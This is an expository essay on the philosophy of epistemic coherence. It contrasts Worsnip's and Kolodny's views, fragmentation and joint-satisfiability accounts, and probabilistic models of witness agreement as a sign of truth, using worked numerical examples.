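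Kolodny also argues that coherence plays no part in good deliberation. Someone who wants to know whether Diana was murdered thinks about the car, the driver and the medical reports, and doesn't ask which answer would make their beliefs more coherent. As Daoust explains in a later paper, Worsnip replies that coherence affects deliberation earlier, by limiting the options. This person can believe that it was murder, believe that it wasn't, or suspend judgment, but should rule out believing both. Kolodny could answer that the evidence would never lead them to believe both anyway.

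The challenge still allows a difference between Ben and Anna, because Ben certainly has a belief that his evidence doesn't support, whereas Anna's two errors may be reasonable beliefs that happened to be false. To isolate coherence, we have to suppose that Anna has gone against her evidence as often and as badly as Ben has. Kolodny would then have no further complaint against Ben, but a dualist would still fault him for being incoherent.

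### When the evidence supports an incoherent combination

Worsnip's main reply is that the Guarantee Hypothesis is false, because evidence can support every part of an incoherent combination. In his example, Miss Marple and her great-niece Mabel are investigating a murder. Their clues don't point to anyone, but Miss Marple, who is famously good at assessing evidence, mistakenly tells Mabel that the clues support believing the vicar did it.

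Mabel now has strong evidence about what her evidence supports. She also has some evidence that the vicar is guilty, since he is more likely to be guilty if a good detective thinks the clues point to him. But Miss Marple's statement bears more directly on what the evidence supports than on what the vicar did. Worsnip compares Miss Marple to an infallible oracle who only tells people what their evidence supports. If the oracle said that Mabel's evidence pointed to the vicar, Mabel could be certain that it did, but not that he was guilty, because evidence sometimes points to an innocent person.

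This could produce a clash, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Miss Marple's statement gives a probability of 0.9 that Mabel's total evidence, the clues and the statement together, supports believing that the vicar did it. If it does, the probability that he is guilty is 0.85, and if it doesn't, 0.2. The overall probability of guilt is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.785. If a claim deserves belief exactly when its probability is above 0.8, Mabel should believe that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt, but she shouldn't believe that he is guilty.

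Mabel's position is then "My evidence decisively supports believing that the vicar did it, but I'm suspending judgment on whether he did." This breaks the rule that people should believe what they think their evidence decisively supports. But both attitudes fit her evidence, so Kolodny can't explain what is wrong with the combination by finding a fault in either attitude.

Accuracy doesn't explain it either. A threshold of 0.8 is right for someone who thinks a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good. If true beliefs score +1 and false ones −4, Mabel's options have these expected scores.

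| What Mabel believes | Does she obey the rule? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt | No | 0.500 |
| That her evidence supports his guilt, and that he is guilty | Yes | 0.425 |
| Neither | Yes | 0 |
| Only that he is guilty | Yes | −0.075 |

The incoherent option has the highest expected accuracy. If Mabel is irrational to choose it, coherence can matter even when it lowers the expected accuracy of her beliefs.

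Mabel couldn't do this calculation herself, because she would then see that the probability of guilt is below 0.8 and that Miss Marple was wrong. Some philosophers would use this point against Worsnip. They think that people can work out what evidence supports by thought alone, and that everyone therefore has conclusive justification for believing the truth about it, whatever a detective tells them. Worsnip calls this view "wild", because it seems to imply that we should all be certain of the right answers to the hardest questions in philosophy. The view also doesn't address cases where people are misled about what evidence they have, rather than about what it supports.

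Another reply appeals to cases in which evidence about someone's reasoning undermines a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses Aisha, a pilot whose evidence strongly supports that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then learns that she may be suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Perhaps she then loses her justification for believing that she has enough fuel, so her evidence doesn't support conflicting attitudes. Worsnip grants that this may work for cases like Aisha's. But Mabel starts with no justification for believing that the vicar did it, so she has none to lose and would instead need more evidence of his guilt.

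Someone could also say that the evidence permits Mabel's two attitudes without requiring them. That wouldn't save the Guarantee Hypothesis, because Mabel could still be incoherent without going against her evidence. To save it, Kolodny's defenders would have to say that she can never be justified in one belief without being justified in the other, even though one is more probable. Worsnip thinks the only explanation for this would be that the alternative is incoherent. Coherence would then help determine how people should respond to evidence, and couldn't be reduced to responding well to it.

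Other philosophers look for a compromise. *Respecting all the evidence* proposes a principle meant to take account of both kinds of evidence without permitting Mabel's combination. Knoks, in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, suggests that we think of requirements of rationality as ideals that can conflict rather than as strict requirements.

The simplest response is that Mabel isn't irrational. Worsnip objects that this begs the question if the only argument for it is that her evidence supports both attitudes, since dualists deny that following the evidence is enough for rationality. But a critic doesn't have to accept his rule. Though odd, Mabel's attitudes don't contradict each other, because her evidence could point to the vicar even if he were innocent. Worsnip himself finds it fairly plausible that evidence never supports both a claim and its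 negation. So Mabel's case may refute the general hypothesis without undermining Kolodny's explanation of Ben's mistake.

The preface paradox is a better test, because the author's beliefs really are inconsistent, although her evidence strongly supports each of them. If the evidence requires or permits her to hold them all, she can be inconsistent without going against it. If the evidence forbids her to believe that her book contains a mistake, the reason seems to be that this belief would make her inconsistent. Worsnip argues that Kolodny's view fails in either case, unless its defenders give up the idea that inconsistency is irrational.

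Many philosophers, including Easwaran, are happy to give that up. Worsnip thinks the author could instead have credence 0.994 that her book contains a mistake without outright believing it. In his view, it is incoherent to believe something one thinks is probably false, but not to withhold belief from something one thinks is very probably true. By the scoring used for the preface earlier, withholding the belief would lower the author's expected accuracy by about one point, and someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to accept that loss.

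Worsnip also asks what people should do when evidence and coherence conflict. He used to think there was no answer, but he now thinks Mabel should put coherence first. She has an excuse for not following her evidence, because she can't know that it misleads her about what it supports. She has no such excuse for being incoherent, because the rule against it applies in every situation and she can see that her attitudes clash.

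Worsnip's other argument is that Mabel can't suspend judgment for the right reasons while she believes that her evidence rules out doing so. He compares her to someone who keeps a promise to meet a friend for lunch because he thinks a tornado will one day hit anyone who breaks a promise. That person does what he has reason to do, but he doesn't understand the reason.

Worsnip regrets that these arguments don't seem to extend to the preface paradox. Unlike Mabel, the author can know exactly what her evidence supports. Even in Mabel's case, an excuse shows only which failure we should forgive, not that coherence is worth having.

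### Why people can't knowingly keep a contradiction

Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, leaves open whether anyone has a reason to be coherent and asks what incoherence is. On his account, a combination of attitudes is incoherent if having those attitudes partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency", which is when the person knows and consciously believes that she has all of them, without deceiving herself. Everyone who has the attitudes must have this disposition, so one person's dislike of a combination doesn't make it incoherent.

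Suppose Ben said calmly, "Diana was murdered, and she wasn't." We would probably think he was joking, or that he didn't believe one half of it. Perhaps he enjoys the murder theory as a story, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. People can knowingly suppose both halves of a contradiction, but they can't easily go on believing both once they notice. Worsnip thinks this is part of the difference between believing something and fantasising about it or supposing it.

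People can still be incoherent when they don't notice, or avoid noticing. Worsnip's example is Fabian, who believes that most women find him extremely attractive. When he thinks about it, he admits that his evidence is poor. So he drives around in his sports car with loud music on until he stops thinking about it, and he keeps the belief.

Dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true and openly say they believe both halves, are an apparent counterexample to Worsnip's account. Worsnip replies that any theory of belief will sometimes imply that people are wrong about what they believe. He adds that anyone who can easily make sense of a dialetheist's beliefs should conclude that those beliefs aren't incoherent. This makes the account hard to refute, because if someone openly maintains a contradiction, Worsnip can say either that she doesn't really believe it or that her beliefs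 aren't incoherent. He accepts that his claims are about how to interpret people's behaviour and don't predict it.

The account doesn't imply that coherence is good, since people might be disposed to remove contradictions without being any better for it. Worsnip does argue that we couldn't tell what others believe without assuming they are mostly coherent. If Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, we infer that he believes there is beer in it. We couldn't infer this if he were just as likely to go there while believing the only beer was in the garage. So perhaps nobody could have beliefs without a good deal of coherence. But Ben has ten beliefs, so he is already coherent enough to have beliefs, and Worsnip's argument gives us no reason to rank him below Anna.

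### Beliefs in separate compartments

If people can hardly ever knowingly believe a contradiction, Ben's two beliefs need an explanation. According to the fragmentation account, one mind can keep incompatible beliefs in separate compartments and use them on different occasions. Ben might rely on the murder theory when he talks about the royal family and on the accident theory when he talks about drunk driving. Each belief affects what he says and does, but he never considers them together.

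In *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Johnston (2022) discusses several ways this can happen. In one example, from Donald Davidson, Carlos is about to take a driving test. He has failed twice and his instructor is discouraging, so he believes he will fail again. This thought is so painful that he also comes to believe he will pass. In another example, the philosopher Tamar Gendler forgot her wallet at a conference, borrowed money from a friend, and then looked for the wallet to put the money in.

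Johnston argues that some inconsistent beliefs are normal in a mind that works well. We think of tables as solid, but we learn from physics that they are mostly empty space, and we may need both beliefs for different purposes. Some contradictions also aren't worth the effort of removing, such as inconsistent beliefs about welding that someone picks up from a lecture and will never think about again.

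These cases suggest that people don't always deserve blame for contradicting themselves. Gendler's lapse was innocent, and she corrected it as soon as she noticed. The person at the welding lecture has hardly done anything wrong. Fabian is easier to criticise, because he deliberately avoids thinking about his evidence. Carlos is somewhere in between, since pain divided his beliefs and he didn't choose to deceive himself. Blame seems to depend on whether the person could have noticed the conflict, had a good reason to look for it, or took steps to avoid seeing it.

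Worsnip's account and fragmentation together make it hard to blame people for incoherence itself. Someone who saw a contradiction clearly and kept both beliefs would be the easiest to blame, but it is doubtful that anyone can do this. Most contradictions survive because people don't see them, and not seeing them is often an excuse. Anna may also keep her beliefs in separate compartments, as Ben does, and just be lucky that they don't conflict. She would then be as much to blame as Ben for failing to compare her beliefs.

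### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, agree with Worsnip that people tend to give up incoherent attitudes when they notice them, but they think he has the explanation backwards. On their view, people realise that their beliefs can't both be true and then reason about which to drop, rather than losing one automatically. If noticing the incoherence explains why people change their minds, it is circular to define incoherence in terms of a disposition to change one's mind.

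They define coherence by what would make each attitude succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. A combination of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which the person still has that combination and all the attitudes succeed. Ben's two beliefs are incoherent because there is no possible world in which both are true.

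The second half of the definition covers people who are incoherent partly because of an attitude they lack. Suppose Priya intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes she will be able to officiate only if she now intends to get ordained. But she doesn't intend to get ordained. In any world where she officiates and her belief is true, she intends to get ordained. So her attitudes can't all succeed unless she changes her mind.

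This definition changes what coherence requires. Suppose Ben believes that the driver was drunk, and that if the driver was drunk, the crash was an accident, but has no opinion on whether it was an accident. Many philosophers would call him incoherent. Fullhart and Martinez disagree, because his two beliefs could both be true while he still had no opinion. On their view, he is incoherent only if he also wants to believe the truth about whether it was an accident.

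They also deal differently with the philosopher who can't decide how to spend his Saturday. On their view, preferring one thing to another involves believing that it is better, so he believes that writing is better than volunteering, volunteering is better than television, and television is better than writing. At least one of these beliefs must be false, so a veritist can explain what is wrong with his preferences after all.

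Mabel passes their test because her attitudes can succeed together. Her evidence could support believing that the vicar did it even while she suspends judgment. Fullhart and Martinez suggest that people like her go wrong in a different way, either by holding an unreasonable belief about their evidence or by failing to believe something it decisively supports. Worsnip designed the case to show that Mabel need not make either mistake, so the disagreement is again about what her evidence supports.

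On this account, Ben's pair of beliefs is faulty because at least one of them must be false. He could know this without learning anything more about Diana, but he would have to learn more to discover errors like Anna's. His score already includes the false belief, though, so the account gives no reason to lower it again.

Rosa (2022), in *Coherence and Knowability*, proposes a similar test with knowledge in place of truth. On this view, incoherent attitudes are defective because they can't all be knowledge at once. This could make a difference between two people who are equally accurate. Suppose that Ben's belief that Diana was not murdered is true but isn't knowledge, because he also believes that she was. All eight of Anna's true beliefs might then be knowledge, while at most seven of Ben's are. If knowledge is worth more than true belief, Anna is better off. But coherence would then matter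 for the sake of knowledge, not for its own sake.

### Reasons against contradicting oneself

Daoust thinks that people who look for a reason to be consistent may be asking for too much. He distinguishes the claim that people ought to be consistent from the weaker claim that they ought not to be inconsistent. He illustrates the difference between these similar-sounding claims with a choice of drinks. A person may have an excellent reason not to drink gin without having a reason to drink everything else, such as petrol.

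He takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Justin Snedegar. An aim gives someone a reason for an option only if no alternative serves it better, but a reason against an option if any alternative does. If the aim is accuracy, the dominance argument shows that Ben has a reason against his pair of beliefs, provided that a false belief reduces accuracy more than a true one adds to it. The argument doesn't give him a reason for every consistent set of beliefs, since some consistent sets are entirely false.

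Daoust can therefore accept both the dominance argument and Kolodny's point that consistent beliefs can all be false. Critics can reply that if we treat all the consistent sets of beliefs as one option, a reason against inconsistency is a reason for that option. Daoust answers that grouping them this way hides the differences between good consistent sets and terrible ones.

Ben can tell from the contradiction alone that he would do better to suspend judgment on Diana's murder. Anna could also do better by dropping a false belief, but she can't tell which one to drop just by checking whether her beliefs are consistent. So we can criticize Ben, but not Anna, for missing an easy chance to be more accurate. A veritist can make the same criticism. Daoust's weaker claim therefore explains why people should avoid contradictions, but it doesn't make coherence valuable apart from accuracy.

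### Integration and understanding

Ernest Sosa, one of the founders of virtue epistemology, gives coherence a value apart from accuracy. In *Sosa on Circularity and Coherence*, Habib and Lehrer quote a manuscript in which Sosa says that broad coherence adds to a person's intellectual merit both by making true beliefs more likely and "because of the integration and harmony that it imports". The merit that comes from integration and harmony doesn't depend on how many of the person's beliefs are true.

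Sosa's broad coherence requires much more than consistency. A person's beliefs must fit her experiences as well as each other, and she must have some view of where her beliefs come from and how reliable those sources are. Someone who sees a cat on a mat can know that it is there without thinking about her eyesight. Sosa calls this animal knowledge. If she also understands that her eyesight is reliable, she can have reflective knowledge. Her defence of her eyesight will eventually be circular, because she has to rely on her own faculties to check them, but Sosa thinks a circular argument can still make her beliefs more coherent.

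Sosa doesn't think that coherence and truth together amount to knowledge. Suppose an evil demon deceives someone about nearly everything, but she is right by luck that there is a fire in front of her. Her belief is true and fits everything else she believes, yet she doesn't know there is a fire. Habib and Lehrer reply that the beliefs she would use to defend it, such as that her senses are reliable, are false. They think she would know if those beliefs were true too. On either view, coherence helps turn true beliefs into reflective knowledge. If reflective knowledge is the better kind of knowledge, coherence can make one of two equally accurate people better off than the other.

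Coherence may also matter for understanding. Sosa (1991), in *The coherence of virtue and the virtue of coherence*, links the desire for understanding with "comprehensive coherence". Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding a subject means grasping how facts about it explain and support one another, and that this is worth more than the same true beliefs held separately. Catherine Elgin goes further and allows falsehoods to contribute to understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as taking up no space, but it still helps people understand how gases behave.

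Suppose Gita and Hugo both know that Diana's driver was drunk and speeding, and that the car crashed. Gita also sees that drink and speed caused the crash, so she can work out what would probably have happened if the driver had been sober. Hugo has only memorised the facts. Gita has one more true belief than Hugo, but if he learns the car's registration number, they will have the same number. Most of us would still say that Gita understands the crash better.

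A veritist could reply that some truths matter more than others, and that the cause of a crash matters more than a registration number. Gita and Hugo would then not be equally accurate once we weight their beliefs by importance. But the veritist has to explain why the cause is more important. If it is because the cause connects and explains the other facts, the weighting already treats integration as valuable. If it is because knowing the cause will lead Gita to more truths later, the veritist avoids that problem but has to say that her understanding adds no value if she never uses it.

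Even if integration is valuable, it doesn't always favour the person who is consistent. Anna's ten beliefs might be unrelated trivia, while Ben might understand the crash in detail but have one belief that conflicts with the rest. Sosa's view could then rank Ben above Anna. Ben's contradiction would count against him only to the extent that it weakened the connections among his other beliefs.

Sosa also values coherence because it helps people reach the truth, but he limits this reason to the actual world. The demon's victim might have beliefs that fit together very well and are nearly all false. If integration is good in itself, she still has something good, even though coherence doesn't help anyone in her world get closer to the truth.

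## The view that coherence matters as a sign of truth

People often judge whether something is true by how well it fits with other things. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives an example from Carneades, a Greek philosopher of the second century BC. A doctor can't diagnose a fever from a fast pulse alone, but can if the patient also has a high temperature, flushing and thirst.

On the indicator view, coherence matters as evidence of truth, and a veritist can accept that. BonJour built a theory of justification on mutual support among beliefs, but he says in a passage reproduced in the Gifford Archives that justification would be "of dubious worth" if it did not help us find truths.

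If a person's beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false, as Elgin (2005) points out in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*. Consistency proves much less, so philosophers who treat coherence as a sign of truth usually mean mutual support. Their standard example is agreement between witnesses.

### Ten suspects and two witnesses

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, one of whom is Smith. All ten are equally likely to be guilty, so the probability that Smith did it is 0.10. Two witnesses, Iris and Jack, each name the culprit 60% of the time. A witness who is wrong is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects.

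If Iris names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises to 0.60. Jack, who has never spoken to Iris, then names Smith too. In 1,000 crimes like this one, Iris and Jack would both name the culprit in 360 and both be wrong in 160. They would name the same innocent person in only a ninth of those 160, or about 18. So they would agree in about 378 cases and be right in 360 of them, or about 95%.

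The agreement is impressive because there are so many ways to be wrong. If there are *n* suspects and each witness is right with probability *p*, the probability that two witnesses who agree are right is:

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)² / (*n* − 1))

van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, takes an equivalent formula from the philosopher Michael Huemer. With only two suspects, agreement between Iris and Jack would give a probability of just 0.69.

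The result also depends on how the witnesses arrive at their answers.

| What happens | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
| Iris names Smith | 0.60 |
| Jack names Smith independently | 0.95 |
| Jack names Smith, but copies Iris half the time | 0.70 |
| Jack names Smith, but always copies Iris | 0.60 |
| Iris and Jack both name Smith, but both guess at random | 0.10 |
| Jack independently names Jones instead | 0.39 |

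If Jack always copies Iris, his report adds no evidence to hers. Asking Iris the same question twice may add little for the same reason. If Iris names Smith and Jack names Jones, at least one of them is wrong, and Smith and Jones are equally likely to be guilty.

Once Iris has named Smith, he is more likely to be guilty, so the probability that Jack will name him rises from 0.10 to 0.38. Their reports are therefore not independent in the simplest statistical sense. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues that the relevant kind of independence is conditional. If we already knew who did it, Iris's report would tell us nothing more about what Jack will say.

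### Whether agreement can create credibility

C. I. Lewis used an analogy with witnesses to explain why we can trust our memories. Any one memory may be mistaken, but many memories that support one another are probably right, just as several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story are probably telling the truth. Lewis thought this works only if each memory or report has some credibility to begin with, because agreement can increase credibility but can't create it.

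BonJour replied that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If enough independent witnesses agree, he argued, the only explanation left is that they are telling the truth, even if we know they are habitual liars. At the time he was defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by supporting one another and don't rest on beliefs that are justified on their own.

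Who is right depends on what "no credibility" means. Van Cleve and Roche take BonJour to mean reports that are no more likely to be true than false. On that reading he is often right. Suppose Iris and Jack each name the culprit only 30% of the time. If Iris alone names Smith, he is probably innocent, but if Jack independently names him too, his probability of guilt rises to 0.62. Agreement helps because 30% is better than the 10% they would get by guessing. If they named the culprit only 5% of the time, their agreement would lower the probability of Smith's guilt to about 0.02. So BonJour's habitual liars can incriminate Smith only if they name the culprit more than 10% of the time.

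Olsson takes "no credibility" to mean that a single report does not change the probability of what it reports. On that reading, BonJour is wrong. If Iris and Jack guess at random, the probability that they both name Smith is 0.01 whether or not he is guilty, so their agreement is no reason to suspect him. Huemer proved this for witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson proved it for witnesses whose reports differ but support each other, as when one says that Robert has a gun and the other says that he is a professional criminal.

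If twenty strangers we believed were guessing all picked Smith out of ten suspects, we would surely suspect him, but we would also stop believing that they were guessing. Agreement can be evidence about how reliable the witnesses are, as well as about what they say.

A later model of Olsson's, which Poston describes, takes this into account. Suppose either that all the witnesses saw the crime clearly and are always right, or that they were all too far away and are guessing. At first there is only a 5% chance that they saw it.

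| Reports naming Smith | Probability that the witnesses saw the crime | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Two | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Three | 0.84 | 0.86 |

One report is no evidence of whether the witnesses saw the crime, because before we know who did it, someone who saw it and someone who is guessing are equally likely to name Smith. Two matching reports are evidence that they saw it, because people who saw the crime always agree and people who are guessing usually don't. But the first report had already made Smith's guilt slightly more likely. Olsson proves that, in his model, agreement between two reports raises the probability of a claim only if each report would have raised it alone. If we were certain that the witnesses were guessing, no amount of agreement would make Smith's guilt more likely.

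Roche thinks coherentists can accept this. Someone who knows nothing about a witness might think the witness is as likely to be a truth-teller, who is always right, as a liar, who is always wrong. If there are ten suspects, one report from such a witness that Smith is guilty raises the probability of his guilt to 0.50, and two independent reports raise it to 0.90. A single report would be worthless only if we thought the witness was nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, which would be an odd assumption about someone we know nothing about.

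Olsson objects that each report then has some credibility before anyone considers whether the reports agree, which BonJour denied. Roche answers that a belief can be credible in this sense without being justified. In a case he adapts from BonJour, Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but doesn't know he has it. This power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The fact that he believes this makes it more likely to be true. But coherentists say that his belief isn't justified, because nothing else he believes supports it.

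Lewis said that we don't need to know how much initial credibility our memories have, as long as they have some, but the amount of agreement we need depends on how much they have. With ten suspects, two witnesses who agree that Smith did it are enough to make his guilt more than 95% likely if each is right 60% of the time. We need four if each is right 30% of the time, and 49 if each is right 11% of the time. So, as Olsson points out, someone who knows only that her memories have some credibility can't tell whether they agree enough for her to rely on them.

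### Poston's reply

Poston accepts the theorems but denies that a person must give each report some weight before noticing that they agree. One night he saw a curious shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom and ignored it. A day later his son said something like "snake", and Poston thought he was playing. A few days after that, his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". He connected the three events only after this, then searched the room and found a snake. Poston says each event meant nothing to him by itself, and that their agreement changed how he saw all of them.

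The standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence can't describe such a change if he started out certain that the events had nothing to do with snakes, because the rule never lowers a credence of 1. Poston compares this to assuming that a coin is fair and then getting 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, when a sensible person would give up the assumption. He suggests that agreement can likewise lead people to return to their underlying standards of evidence and reassess each report.

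Poston also offers a model that keeps the standard rule but treats "the evidence is coherent" as a further fact that a person can learn. In this model, a single report that fits with nothing else has no effect on the probability, but getting two reports and learning that they cohere raises it. The model shows only that this can happen, and Poston acknowledges that in other models with the same conditions on single reports, learning that the reports cohere lowers the probability.

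Some critics have objected to Poston that an ideal reasoner would have become very slightly more confident that there was a snake when the toddler spoke. Even if they are wrong, Poston's story is about a person who didn't realise that his sources were any good, so it doesn't help BonJour with sources that have no connection with the truth. If the children had been naming animals at random, their agreement would have been a coincidence.

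### Whether more support means more truth

Even if mutual support is a sign of truth, more of it may not be a better sign. Olsson asks whether a set of reports that support each other more strongly is always more likely to be entirely true than a set with weaker mutual support, when the sources for both sets are equally reliable and equally independent.

Answering this requires a way to measure support. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives the highest score, 1, to witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Suppose that in one case two people report that a die landed on one, and in another case 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two". The measure gives the two people a higher score because they agree perfectly, but the hundred are better evidence.

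The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji measures how much more likely the claims are to be true together than they would be if they were unrelated:

P(*A* and *B*) / (P(*A*) × P(*B*))

If two witnesses both name Smith, this formula gives 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10) = 10. If both say only that the culprit is one of the ten suspects, their statements are certain to be true, but they score only 1 / (1 × 1) = 1.

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that no ranking of sets of claims by coherence guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. They assume that the ranking puts all the sets in a single order using only the probabilities of the claims in them, that the sets can be of any size, and that the sources are independent and partially reliable.

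An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Two sets contain three claims each. For each set, three independent witnesses report one claim each. A strong witness is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a weak witness is twice as likely.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true, before any reports | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 10% | 0% |
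| Exactly two false | 0% | 50% |
| All three false | 80% | 40% |
| All three true, after reports from strong witnesses | 90% | 95% |
| All three true, after reports from weak witnesses | 40% | 36% |

Set B is more likely to be entirely true if the witnesses are strong, because a single mistake can make Set A go wrong. If the witnesses are weak, Set A is more likely, because they often make two mistakes and Set B is more vulnerable to those. So neither ranking of the two sets holds for witnesses of every quality.

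A defender of the indicator view can give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked, and say that one set is more coherent than another only if it does better however reliable the witnesses are. This fits *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, where Bovens and Hartmann describe coherence as a property that increases our confidence in what independent and partially reliable sources tell us. The drawback is that some sets can't be compared. The impossibility result doesn't affect the simpler claim that agreement between Iris and Jack makes Smith's guilt more likely.

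### Adding beliefs to make a story fit

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave a simpler argument against the indicator view. A detective has good evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, including a motive and several eyewitnesses. But a credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Adding the belief about the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together better. But the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, because it includes everything in the smaller set and one more claim that could be false. Klein and Warfield conclude that making beliefs more coherent can make them less likely to be true.

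Olsson replies that they compare the claims without considering that the detective has come to believe them. Suppose that before she learned about the twin, her original beliefs had a 30% chance of all being true. The new evidence explains the alibi and raises this to 80%. If the belief about the twin is 95% likely given the others, the larger set has a 76% chance of being entirely true. This is slightly lower than the original beliefs' current 80%, but much higher than their earlier 30%.

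Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, answers that our goal is to have true beliefs, not a system in which every belief is true. Suppose someone has ten unrelated beliefs, each 90% likely to be true, and adds another of the same kind. The probability that all of them are true falls from 35% to 31%, but the expected number of true beliefs rises from 9 to 9.9. If that fall were a reason not to add the belief, it would also be a reason not to adopt any other uncertain belief, even one that fits with what we already believe.

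### Stories that fit because somebody made them up

A good novel can be far more coherent than a true account of a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related objection that, for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent system incompatible with it. If coherence were enough to justify beliefs, both systems would be justified, even though they couldn't both be true.

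Elgin compares *Middlemarch* with the theft of a schoolgirl's Latin book. The three possible witnesses are a girl who is often distracted, a boy who forgets his glasses, and a habitual liar. They don't speak to one another, but all three say that the thief had spiked green hair. Nobody expects a textbook thief to look like that, so they probably didn't all infer it or make it up. The best explanation of their agreement is that they saw him. But the best explanation of why *Middlemarch* is coherent is that George Eliot was a good novelist. Elgin concludes that coherence counts in favour of a story only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the story is at least roughly true.

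The witness model supports her view. If the same person wrote both Iris's and Jack's statements without knowing anything about the crime, their agreement would leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.10. Similarly, if somebody invented the parts of a conspiracy theory to fit together, their coherence doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

But we need other beliefs to work out why a story fits together. A reader who looks up from *Middlemarch* sees that she is not in a nineteenth-century drawing room, and she trusts her eyes rather than the book. Elgin thinks coherence explains this too. We have learned that beliefs based on sight usually fit with later experience, while premonitions don't. We also know that novels are mostly fiction.

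Van Cleve doubts that this explains why we should trust our eyes. A person with a one-track mind might have fantasies that fit perfectly with his later ones. If we object that only agreement with later perceptions counts, we have already given perception special weight.

Van Cleve also points out that agreement between witnesses counts for little if we are only dreaming that they testified, or reading about them in a novel. So we need to know that the reports exist, and agreement between them can't establish that. We also need to know which facts make others more likely. An overturned bin supports someone's memory of a skunk only because of what we know about skunks, and we learned that partly from memory. He concludes that either we know some of these things directly, or they can help us gain knowledge even when we don't know them.

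On the indicator view, we need to know how well beliefs fit together, and also know, or at least be right about, where they came from, to tell whether their mutual support is a sign of truth.

### What this means for Anna and Ben

Suppose we already know that Anna and Ben each have eight true beliefs out of ten. Checking their beliefs for coherence then adds nothing to what we know about how many are true. Ben's contradiction proves only that at least one of his beliefs is false, and the way Anna's beliefs support one another might have suggested only that most of hers were true. Olsson similarly calls coherence "impotent" for people who are never wrong, because their beliefs are already certain to be true.

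The contradiction can still help us find Ben's errors. Before we notice it, each of his beliefs is 80% likely to be true. Afterwards, we know that exactly one of the two beliefs about Diana is false, so the other eight beliefs contain one error. Each of those eight is 87.5% likely to be true, and each of the two about Diana is 50% likely. But Ben is no less accurate than we thought, and once we know which of his beliefs are true, we can't learn anything more about them from the contradiction.

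Ben's contradiction may be evidence about his other beliefs. Suppose half the people with eight true beliefs out of ten check new opinions against old ones. They never contradict themselves, and 85% of their later beliefs will be true. The other half don't check. One in five of them contradicts himself, and only 75% of their later beliefs will be true. Ben must be in the second group, so we should expect 75% of his later beliefs to be true. Anna hasn't contradicted herself, so she could be in either group, and we should expect about 81% of hers to be true.

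This difference comes entirely from the assumption that people who check their beliefs are more accurate later. If they aren't, Ben's contradiction is no evidence about his later beliefs. It could even be a good sign, if people who read widely come across more conflicting claims and also learn more. If we knew that Anna and Ben were equally accurate in all their beliefs, including future ones, the contradiction wouldn't predict any further difference in their accuracy. Researchers have to measure how well contradictions predict other errors in real people.

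## The view that limited reasoners should give up coherence for accuracy

Checking beliefs against one another takes time that a person could spend finding things out. Some psychologists and philosophers therefore think that people should tolerate a good deal of incoherence, because the ways of thinking that make their beliefs most accurate sometimes lead them to contradict themselves. This advice is meant for people with limited time, memory and computing power, so whether it is right depends partly on facts about such people, including whether the more coherent ones are also more accurate.

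### Looking for the costs of incoherence

Psychologists judge thinking by two kinds of standard. Coherence criteria concern whether a person's judgments fit together, while correspondence criteria concern how well the judgments match the world or how well the person does by acting on them. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond used these labels in 1996, but Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, credit Hastie and Rasinski with first drawing the distinction in 1988.

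Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that coherence is useful only where it helps people reach some other goal. In one of their examples, someone is 99% confident that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and 1% confident that it does, so her credences are coherent. Someone else is 99.9% confident that it does and 1% confident that it doesn't, so her credences are incoherent because they add up to 100.9%. HIV does cause AIDS, so the incoherent person's Brier score is about 0.0001 and the coherent person's is about 1.96. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the coherent person's, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment caused some 330,000 deaths.

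Like the comparison of Ella with Finn, this shows that an incoherent person can be far more accurate than a coherent one, but not that incoherence is never a fault.

A common argument for coherence is that incoherent people lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might repeatedly pay a little to swap the option he has for one he prefers, only to return to the option he started with. Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that this happens. They found 107 articles on the subject but no case of a person whom others had continually exploited in this way.

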